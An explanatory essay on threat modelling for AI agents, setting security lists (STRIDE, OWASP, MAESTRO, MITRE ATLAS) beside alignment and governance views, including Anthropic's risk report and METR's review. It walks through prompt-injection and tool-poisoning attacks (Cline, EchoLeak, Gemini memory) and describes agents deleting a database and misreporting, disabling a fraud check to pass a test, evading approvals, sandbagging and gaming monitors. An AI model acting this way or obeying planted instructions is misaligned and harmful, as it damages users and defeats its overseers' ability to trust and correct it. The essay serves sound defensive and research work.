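# Threat modelling for AI agents: combining security, alignment and governance threats

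## What a threat model is and why AI agents have three kinds of list

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, how it could happen, what harm it would cause, and what the system's owners do about it. The practice developed in software security in the late 1990s. Engineers designing a program tried to work out how someone might steal its data or forge its records, then changed the design to prevent it.

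An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. Older threat modelling practice does not fit agents well. Outsiders can attack an agent much as they can any program, but the model can also do damage that nobody asked for, and a firm can use an agent in a way that harms people even when the agent does exactly what the firm wants. Three professions study these cases, mostly separately, and each keeps its own list of threats. Security engineers list attacks. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI models pursue the aims their developers intended, list ways a model may act against its instructions. Governance specialists, who work on law, standards and oversight, list harms to the public and to institutions. A firm that runs an agent has reason to read all three lists, though a word may mean different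 things in different lists.

### The basic words

An ordinary sales system can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, describes a fictional firm whose salespeople send accounting files from their laptops to a central server, which calculates the sales figures and produces a weekly report.

An asset is anything of value that someone could damage or lose. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts intangible things such as reputation as assets, along with hardware and data. The sales firm's assets include its records and the server's availability on the last day of the quarter.

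"Threat" is a looser term. NIST's glossary entry *threat* gathers more than twenty definitions. Most describe a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or individuals through an information system, but one defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of harm, which other writers would call part of the risk. NIST's *vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. "Trigger" includes accidents, and NIST's *threat source* likewise covers both deliberate exploitation and situations that set off a weakness by chance. An attacker is a person or group that means to do harm. If the server accepts files without checking who sent them, that is a vulnerability. A competitor who sends false figures is an attacker, while a salesperson who uploads last year's file by mistake is a threat source but not an attacker.

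A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that its owners trust from the parts they do not. Here it runs between the laptops and the server, because someone who controls a laptop can send the server anything. Hernan and colleagues also describe a disagreement about data that moves only inside the boundary. A strict theorist would ignore this data because everything inside is trusted by definition, while a practitioner would object that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues sympathise with both views and suggest matching effort to exposure. The practitioner's objection is much stronger when there is an AI model inside the boundary.

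The term "hazard" comes from safety engineering, which studies harm whether or not there is an attacker. The *STPA Handbook* (Thomas), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. In its example of a nuclear plant, engineers cannot control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. Khlaaf concludes that threat modelling should not be the main tool for harms that an AI system causes, and that a safety assessment should include the threat model as one part.

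### Four questions and six categories

A broader reading of threat modelling avoids some of that objection. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the practice to four questions. "What are we working on?" is meant to produce a shared picture of the system, often a diagram of how data moves through it. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because it focuses the team on what they can still change easily. He deliberately leaves the word "threat" out of "What can go wrong?" so that executives and engineers can both answer without arguing over terms. "What are we going to do about it?" allows for accepting a risk or passing it to someone else, as well as fixing it. "Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time.

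These questions don't require an attacker, and Shostack applies them to crossing a busy street. Shostack also says that every threat model has a perspective, and that teams do better when they state theirs. Much of the difference between the three kinds of list arises because people answer the second question from different perspectives.

Security engineers usually use a checklist to answer that question. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Each of its six letters stands for a kind of threat, and each threat violates one property that a secure system should have. The definitions below follow a post Shostack wrote while at Microsoft, and most of the examples come from the sales system that Hernan and colleagues describe.

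| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | In the sales system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | A rival firm's machine poses as the sales server |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code | Someone alters sales figures on their way to the server |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action one took | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies it |
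| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to it | A competitor reads the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Availability | Blocking or degrading a service | An attacker makes the server unreachable at the quarter's end |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining powers without permission | An outsider gets to run commands on the server |

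To use the list, an engineer breaks the system into parts and checks each part against the six threats. A running program is open to all six. Data in storage or in transit is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. People and outside services at the system's edges are open to spoofing and repudiation. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that checking the parts proves nothing about the whole system. Parts that resist a threat individually may be vulnerable to it when combined, often because the larger system breaks an assumption that one part relied on.

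### How to read an attack tree

STRIDE gives an engineer categories of threat, while an attack tree shows the paths an attacker could take to a goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is at the top, and below it are four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. These are OR branches because any one of them is enough. Further down, an attacker who hopes to overhear the combination must listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination aloud. This is an AND branch because both steps must succeed.

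The analyst then assigns values to the lowest steps and works up the tree. If each step is marked possible or impossible, an OR branch is possible when any step beneath it is, and an AND branch only when all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR branch takes the cost of its cheapest option and an AND branch takes the sum of its steps. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, at $20,000. If a pay rise increases the cost of the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack is to threaten that person instead, at $60,000.

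Schneier adds that the numbers mean little without knowing who is attacking, since organised criminals may resort to blackmail but bored graduate students seldom do. Prices of this kind describe an attacker looking for the cheapest way in, so they are a poor guide to a system that reaches the safe while trying to do its job.

### What an agent adds

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. Such a system may include several sub-agents and may run with little or no human oversight. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026)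 reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that existing cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

The most familiar change is that an agent reads text from strangers. A conventional program can keep instructions and data apart, but a language model receives both as text and may treat a sentence in a web page or an email as an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in what the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

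The attack is damaging because agents hold permissions. If an agent may publish software, a stranger who plants a sentence in the text it reads can make it publish software. Every access check passes, because the credential is genuine and the agent has the right to use it. An engineer can file the case under elevation of privilege, since the stranger gained a power they did not have before, but there is no faulty access check to repair.

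A case from February 2026 shows both features. Cline, a coding tool, used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports. According to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow*, someone combined prompt injection with a weakness in the project's build system to obtain credentials for publishing the tool, and an unauthorised version then installed a second AI agent on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying a security blog, reports that the instruction was planted in the title of a bug report and that the unauthorised version was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. Cline said that the extra agent was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data. The damage was small because of what the intruder chose to install, but the same method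 could have delivered something worse.

In such an attack, an agent that keeps notes may write down a planted instruction today and act on it next week, long after the web page or email is gone. The attack can also spread across systems, because agents read what other agents write. The old warning that safe parts can form an unsafe whole applies more strongly when the parts take instructions in plain language.

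The threats so far all involve an attacker. The NIST notice also names a risk from models that nobody has compromised, which may threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability because they pursue misaligned objectives or exhibit specification gaming, meaning that they meet a goal as stated but not as intended. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites work in which agents on harmless tasks met an obstacle and got past it by exploiting vulnerabilities, disabling defences and bypassing the controls that stop data from leaving. An agent that keeps trying until something works can, without malice, create the exact conditions that trigger a rare flaw. This undercuts a habit of thought that safety engineers and security engineers share. Hernan and colleagues observed that one may dismiss a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising at random, unless an attacker is there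 to set up those conditions.

### Who counts what as a threat

Security specialists define a threat as something an adversary could do to the system. They assume the adversary exists. Hernan and colleagues tell designers to assume that someone will want their data, even if they cannot imagine why. Security specialists also tend to accept the owner's purpose without questioning it, and try to keep the system doing what its owner wants. They want to prevent a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Their lists for agents, such as the one from the security foundation OWASP, therefore contain attacks and weaknesses.

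Alignment specialists start from the model. They define a threat as an action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take, especially one that serves an aim its developers never intended. They assume that training can leave a model with such aims and that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. They want to prevent a model from acting on those aims where people cannot notice, correct or stop it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this in security terms as the "agentic insider threat", by analogy with an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the firm's goals and passes every audit. The survey's claim that no test before deployment can detect such an agent is true only by definition, because the term covers only agents that behave well under test. The claim is a fair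 argument for monitoring agents in use, but how many misaligned models the tests do catch is an empirical question.

Governance specialists ask what happens to people outside the firm, and who answers for it. They do not take the owner's purpose as given. Khlaaf objects to using "alignment" as a synonym for safety because a system can meet its developers' intentions in full and still harm others, so the intentions themselves need examining. Governance specialists do assume that firms will not always bear the consequences of the harm they cause, and that law, standards and outside scrutiny can change how firms behave. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response*, from a group that campaigns on AI risk, draws on legal and institutional ways of keeping humans in control and on the resilience of society. Governance specialists want to prevent harm to the public, decisions for which nobody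 is accountable, and institutions becoming unable to do their work.

The three kinds of list overlap. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes unintentional failures from intentional adversaries. That distinction works for a crash or a burglar but not for a misaligned agent, which no outsider directs but which may choose its steps as purposefully as an intruder would. *AI Security Priorities* treats such agents as combining the hard parts of insider and outsider threats. Governments have begun to address the concerns of all three professions together. When CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with partner bodies from five countries, including the US, it named privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps in a single sentence. TechInformed gives the guidance's five headings as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour,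 structural, and accountability risks. Shared headings are a start, but they leave open whether a privilege risk and a behaviour risk are two threats or two stages of the same one.

### The example agent

One invented example makes such questions easier to settle. A team of coding agents maintains a firm's payment software. The agents read bug reports that anyone on the internet can file. They hold a credential for the firm's cloud account, publish software packages that other firms install, and keep notes from one session to the next. One engineer reviews a sample of their changes. "The example agent" means this whole team, with its tools and notes.

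Its trust boundary has at least two awkward crossings. Bug reports come in from strangers, as they did at Cline, and packages go out to firms that trust the publisher. The notes are a less obvious case, because they sit inside the boundary but their contents may have come from outside it.

An attack tree starts with one bad outcome at the top, such as a harmful package that reaches customers. On one branch, a stranger plants an instruction in a bug report AND the resulting change escapes the engineer's review. On another, with no stranger involved, an agent that cannot get a test to pass disables a fraud check to finish the task AND the change escapes review. A security engineer would draw the planted instruction, and an alignment researcher would draw the disabled check. A governance specialist would look at the step the branches share and ask why only one person reviews changes to software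 that moves other people's money, why that person reads only a sample, and who bears the loss when they miss a harmful change.

How the firm measures risk partly determines which branch it should spend money on. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Tail risk is the risk from rare outcomes with very large losses. A clumsy change that wastes an hour of the engineer's time every week adds steadily to expected loss but hardly anything to tail risk. A corrupted payment package that every customer installs on the same night adds to tail risk even if it is very unlikely.

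## Security lists for agents: OWASP, MAESTRO and MITRE ATLAS

A security engineer could add branches to the example agent's attack tree from three published lists. OWASP sorts threats by type of weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, hosts a method called MAESTRO that sorts threats by the part of the system they affect. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS that sorts them by the attacker's goal at each stage. The same attack can appear in all three under different names, as prompt injection does.

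### Prompt injection step by step

The attacker writes an instruction into something the agent will probably read later. When a legitimate user gives the agent an ordinary task, the agent fetches the material it needs, including the planted instruction. The software around the model combines the user's request and the fetched material into one body of text, the context, and passes it to the model. If the model treats the planted instruction as a request, it changes its plan and the agent carries out the new one.

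*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-leader of OWASP's work on agents, gives an example based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends a company an email containing a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends the old emails and attachments to the outsider. The employee never clicks on anything suspicious, and Copilot uses the employee's own permissions throughout.

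This is indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the agent. In October 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a triggered variant, in which a later event activates the instruction.

Filtering out planted text is unreliable because an attacker can always reword it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, prefers to block the effect the attacker wants, and cites a defence called CaMeL. CaMeL works out the agent's steps from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later can supply data but cannot add steps. It modestly reduced the share of tasks an agent completed in AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and travel errands, from 84% to 77%. CaMeL suits errands where the user's request determines what has to be done, but it suits the example agent less well, because an agent told to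 fix whatever a bug report describes has to take part of its task from a stranger.

### OWASP: ten types of weakness

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with work from more than 100 contributors. The ten entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents.

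Goal hijack means that an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, usually through prompt injection. EchoLeak is the standard example. Goal hijack can be hard to distinguish from tool misuse. In Sotiropoulos's example of tool misuse, an attacker's input leads an agent that clears out old records to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them and emails a summary, with the affected data, to an outside address, though its goal has arguably not changed.

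In memory poisoning, the attacker's text stays in the agent's memory after the session ends. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and influenced its answers weeks later. According to the slides, firms increasingly adapt agents by giving them memories instead of retraining them. Retraining happens in a controlled setting, but an agent in use may write to its memory every day, so a risk that used to belong to training now arises in ordinary operation.

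In a cascading failure, one agent makes an error and other agents accept it and make it worse. Suppose a monitoring agent mistakes normal network traffic for an attack. Other agents trust the alert and cause an outage by isolating parts of the network and shutting down services. An attacker could plant the false alert, but the monitoring agent could also generate it by mistake.

OWASP's entry on rogue agents comes closest to the concerns of alignment researchers. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the entry as misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. In later slides, Sotiropoulos attributes rogue behaviour to repeated injections, compromised components and "behavioural drift". The first two causes imply an attacker, and he does not explain what causes the drift. Yet the example given involves no attacker. An agent on the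 coding platform Replit invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database, and gave misleading answers instead of reporting the loss.

Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting such cases. Responders can start much of this work before they know whether an intruder or the model itself caused the incident.

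Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the risks on the list are not theoretical. They name a case for six of the ten entries, but none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Some of the six cases were demonstrations by researchers. In one, the security firm Positive Security got Auto-GPT, an early agent, to run commands from a web page and break out of its sandbox. The list is reasonable evidence that these weaknesses exist, but weak evidence of how often attackers use them.

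OWASP describes remedies in a separate guide for builders and defenders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, dated 10 November 2026. It covers secure design, identity and access, runtime protection, supply chains and testing, for both single agents and teams of agents.

### MAESTRO: seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, February 2025) introduced MAESTRO, which stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. An engineer splits the system into seven layers, works through a list of threats for each, and then looks for threats that cross layers. The engineer then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and keeps monitoring the system as it changes.

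| Layer | In the example agent | One of Huang's threats |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | People who file bug reports, and firms that install the packages | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate service |
| 6. Security and compliance | The engineer's review and the access rules | An attacker corrupts the data that a security agent relies on |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Test results and activity logs | False monitoring data hides an incident |
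| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud account | An intruder uses the firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 2. Data operations | The notes kept between sessions | An attacker alters stored data |
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |

MAESTRO's layers are most useful for tracing how an attack moves through a system. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks in through the infrastructure at layer 4, reaches a running agent, and plants false data in the agent's data store at layer 2. The model is trained on that data at its next update, which corrupts the model itself at layer 1. An engineer using OWASP's list could find entries for the stages of this attack but would have to work out their order without the list's help.

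MAESTRO's drawback is its length. Layer 7 alone has thirteen threats, from impersonation to manipulation of the prices that agents charge, and Huang leaves the engineer to judge which ones matter. A small firm might reasonably start with OWASP's list of ten and use MAESTRO's layers to check for gaps.

### MITRE ATLAS: sixteen tactics

ATLAS describes an attack as a series of moves. A tactic is the attacker's goal in a move, such as getting into the system or stealing a password, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists sixteen tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one. MITRE evidently thinks that attackers of AI systems have much the same goals as other intruders and differ mainly in their methods.

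The ATLAS catalogue is growing fast. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases. It also reports that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies.

MITRE added its first techniques specific to agents in October 2025, working with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. These techniques included taking credentials from an agent's configuration and sending stolen data out through a tool the agent is allowed to use. In January 2026 MITRE added the use of a victim's agent as a command channel, where the attacker injects instructions that make the agent fetch and run further commands, sometimes with orders not to tell the user. In March it added the takeover of an agent that runs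 on someone's computer, which gives the attacker whatever access the agent has.

MITRE also added tool poisoning in March, and divided it into three variants at the end of July. In the first, an attacker hides instructions in the description that tells the model what a tool does. This may work even if the agent never uses that tool, because the description sits in the context beside those of trusted tools and can change how the agent uses them. In the second, the attacker alters the tool's code, so that an email tool, for example, sends each message correctly but also copies it to a stranger. In the third, the tool returns an answer that contains instructions. MITRE separates all three from the case where a legitimate tool fetches a page that contains planted text. The distinction matters for defence because removing a poisoned tool doesn't protect the agent from planted text on a web page.

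MITRE labels the maturity of each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Realized means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. MITRE rates poisoned code as Realized, poisoned descriptions as Demonstrated and poisoned answers as Feasible. OWASP's list has no such grading. MITRE's labels don't show how often attackers use a technique, so a firm cannot turn them directly into probabilities.

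ATLAS breaks attacks into moves, so analysts can compare one attack with another. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. A defence against one of these techniques should stop several attacks at once. But because ATLAS is built from known attacks, it will cover few of the harms that no attacker has yet tried or that need no attacker.

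### Can STRIDE be stretched to cover agents?

Huang proposes a new method because older ones fall short. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but argues that it is too narrow to cover attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data. Huang also finds that it is poorly suited to agents' unpredictable decisions and does not explicitly cover how several agents affect one another.

Huang makes a similar criticism of LINDDUN, a checklist for privacy threats. Its seven categories are linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Huang says that it leaves out data poisoning, denial of service and model theft, and only partly considers how an agent's independent decisions affect privacy. The first point is a little unfair, because LINDDUN was never meant to cover general security. A firm that uses both LINDDUN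 and STRIDE will also find that they conflict over non-repudiation, which means that people cannot deny what they did. STRIDE treats this as a property to protect, while LINDDUN treats it as a threat because people sometimes need to be able to deny things. A complete log of an agent's work with customers would therefore provide the non-repudiation required under STRIDE but be a privacy threat under LINDDUN.

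Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* is a good test of Huang's claim about STRIDE. The toolkit checks an agent's proposed actions against a firm's rules before they run. Microsoft draws four trust boundaries, which separate agents from people, other agents, tools, and the systems that build and release software. It lists threats in all six STRIDE categories. For example, spoofing includes an agent impersonating a trusted colleague, and tampering includes altering rules or logs. Runaway agents and cascading failures count as denial of service, and an agent that exceeds its intended scope counts as elevation of privilege.

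This answers much of Huang's objection. An engineer can file poisoned training data under tampering and a stolen model under information disclosure. Microsoft handles agents that affect one another by drawing a boundary between them, which STRIDE has always allowed.

This stretching has a limit, however. Microsoft's six-row table omits goal hijack and rogue behaviour, which appear instead in a list of threats to each component and in a second table that matches threats to controls. Microsoft keeps a separate mapping to OWASP's ten entries. Microsoft also lists risks that remain after all the controls, including three in which the agent or tool can do harm without breaking a rule: valid rules that permit too much, people who approve unsafe actions under time pressure, and outside tools that behave unsafely within their allowed scope.

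The disabled fraud check in the example agent is the same kind of case. The agent has permission to edit the code, so it gains no privilege and impersonates nobody. An engineer could call the edit tampering, but if tampering includes authorised changes that turn out badly, every bug would count as tampering. STRIDE is still workable for classifying attacks on agents. But the main use of a checklist is to help people think of threats, and STRIDE will seldom lead anyone to think of an agent that does harm with permissions it properly holds.

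### Where the security lists stop

In ATLAS, the descriptions of all sixteen tactics begin with "The adversary is". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026, likewise sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life. Huang names misaligned goals as a gap in older methods, but the example is a trading agent that has become corrupted, and the matching threat in layer 7 is that attackers manipulate an agent's goals. Apart from OWASP's tenth entry, these lists have no clear place for a model that develops a bad goal without outside help.

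Tallam deliberately leaves such models out and explains why. The paper proposes a control system that makes decisions about an agent's actions at seven points, from the first plan to the final record. A component called the "reasoning plane" makes each decision, and the firm's existing controls over networks, identity, devices and data enforce it. The reasoning plane can allow, refuse, pause, narrow, modify, defer or reverse an action, or refer it to a person.

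A central idea is that authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. If A₁ to Aₙ are the sets of permissions held by each person or agent in a chain, the last agent may use only what they all share:

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Expired permissions do not count. Suppose an engineer may read, edit and publish, a planning agent may read and edit, and a coding agent holds a credential to edit and publish. When the engineer's request reaches the coding agent through the planning agent, the coding agent may only edit, because that is the only permission all three hold. An attacker who hijacks the coding agent cannot make it publish, even though its credential alone would allow it.

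Tallam sets alignment aside because the system limits what an agent may do, regardless of why the agent tries to do it. It blocks a forbidden action whether the model proposing it was hijacked, confused or misaligned. Tallam treats alignment as an earlier stage, handled by the people who train the model.

This is a sensible division of labour. A firm can seldom tell in the moment why an agent has done something odd, so it even helps that the control works without that knowledge. But the exclusion is harder to defend in a threat model.

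Rules stop only what someone thought to forbid. Tallam partly anticipates this by including threats in which each step is permitted but the combination does harm, such as reading a confidential file and then writing to an outsider. But someone still has to specify the harmful combinations in advance, and may not include the disabled fraud check. Microsoft's toolkit allows every action if nobody loads any rules.

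Alignment also affects how often an agent tries to get past its controls. Another of Tallam's threats is approval evasion, where an agent reaches a risky result by a route that the approval rule does not cover. This can happen without an attacker. A model that tries every alternative when blocked will do this more often than one that gives up, so a firm needs to know how its model responds to obstacles to estimate the likelihood.

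Tallam's argument is weakest on false statements. The paper treats an inaccurate summary as a model quality problem and therefore out of scope. But a person asked to approve a risky action may well rely on the agent's own summary, so a false summary can get a harmful action approved even when the approval control works as designed. OWASP recognises this problem in its entry on human trust, though in Sotiropoulos's explanation of that entry, an attacker again feeds the agent misleading information.

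There is also little evidence yet on how well the whole architecture works. Tallam tested the component that applies the rules, and it handled permissions correctly in every trial, taking microseconds per decision. Tallam leaves a test with live agents to later work.

### The ten entries and the example agent

Some of OWASP's entries need an attacker when an engineer applies them to the example agent, and others do not.

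| OWASP entry | What could happen | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | A bug report contains an instruction to send payments to a new account | Yes |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent told to clear old files deletes live payment records | No |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | A stranger exploits an agent that only sorts bug reports but has inherited the publishing credential | Yes |
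| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A helper tool that the agents trust turns malicious in an update | Yes |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | An agent runs a script from a bug report to reproduce the fault | Yes |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A planted note says that one security test is safe to skip | Yes |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message says that another agent has checked a change | Yes |
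| 8. Cascading failures | One agent wrongly marks a change as tested, and the others build on it and publish | No |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident but false summary persuades the engineer to approve a harmful change | No |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent disables the fraud check to pass a test and leaves this out of its report | No |

The ten rows overlap. A single malicious bug report could hijack an agent's goal, leave a false note for the next session, spread to the other agents and produce a summary that misleads the engineer. That attack falls under at least four rows, so a firm that estimated a loss for each row and added them up would count it at least four times.

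## An alignment threat model: Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Four of OWASP's ten weaknesses could harm the example agent's owner without any attacker. Alignment researchers start from cases like these. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It covers only incidents severe enough to do significant damage to humanity.

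### Who means harm, and who knows about it

The four areas differ mainly in who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user tells the system to do something harmful that its developer did not intend, such as helping with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Mistakes involve no bad intent, as when an agent running a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

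Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because each area needs different remedies. They exclude mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on mistakes by AI. They also exclude structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply. This leaves misuse and misalignment, where an adversary works against the developer and technical defences can help.

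The areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Prompt injection is also hard to classify, because the person who means harm is not the user and the agent may not realise what it is doing.

Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" very broadly, and a lot depends on it. It covers a model with an instinctive bias and a model that training has taught to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good, and it doesn't require the model to hide anything. Even with this broad meaning, it can be hard to tell misalignment from a mistake. A coding agent that disables a fraud check because it takes the check for dead code has made a mistake, which a more capable model would make less often. If the agent understands what the check does and that the firm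 wants it, disabling it is misalignment, and a more capable model might only do it more skilfully.

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers try to train a model that doesn't pursue bad aims. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider by limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

### Could it, would it, and would anyone stop it?

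Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies this way of thinking to the models the company had by 15 July 2026. Its part on misalignment is about catastrophic harm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the danger as a model that has access to an organisation's systems and tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions.

Anthropic distinguishes routes to harm by where the model is working and whether anyone could reverse the damage. It considers catastrophe more likely to come from use inside Anthropic than from customers' use. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic staff rely heavily on an unreleased model, Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. A misaligned model in that position could interfere with the company's research or the training of later models. Anthropic treats diffuse sandbagging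 as a separate route, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks so that no single failure looks suspicious.

The argument has eight main claims. Most of them answer one of three questions, about capability, propensity and opportunity.

| Question | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Capability: could a model do it? | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
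| Propensity: would it? | Known misalignment has low expected harm |
| | Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely |
| | Severe misalignment that is unknown and depends on context has low expected harm |
| | Misalignment that someone engineered on purpose poses low risk |
| Opportunity: would safeguards allow it? | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
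| | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| Completeness: is any route missing? | The threat modelling is sufficient |

Covert capabilities are, roughly, abilities to plan and do harm without anyone noticing. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour in almost every situation, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in some.

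Anthropic has least confidence in its safeguards against a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment, so its argument depends on such misalignment being very unlikely. It offers four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic says only that each kind of evidence makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which is weaker than its overall conclusion.

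That can be legitimate. Suppose each kind of evidence cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Four independent kinds would cut them to 1/81 of their original value. But if the four share a weakness, the combined reduction could be much smaller. For example, models may recognise tests and behave well in them, which would affect both the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may be aware of evaluation more often than it believes. It also warns that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

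The evidence on safeguards has gaps as well. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and how much Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. That grading pressure matters because many monitors read the reasoning, and a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may write reasoning that is less informative to a monitor.

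Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April, had shown a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but it did not think this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions. By August, it had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The rating is not a number, so readers cannot compare it directly with a probability threshold.

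### The same conclusion for a different reason

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

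METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

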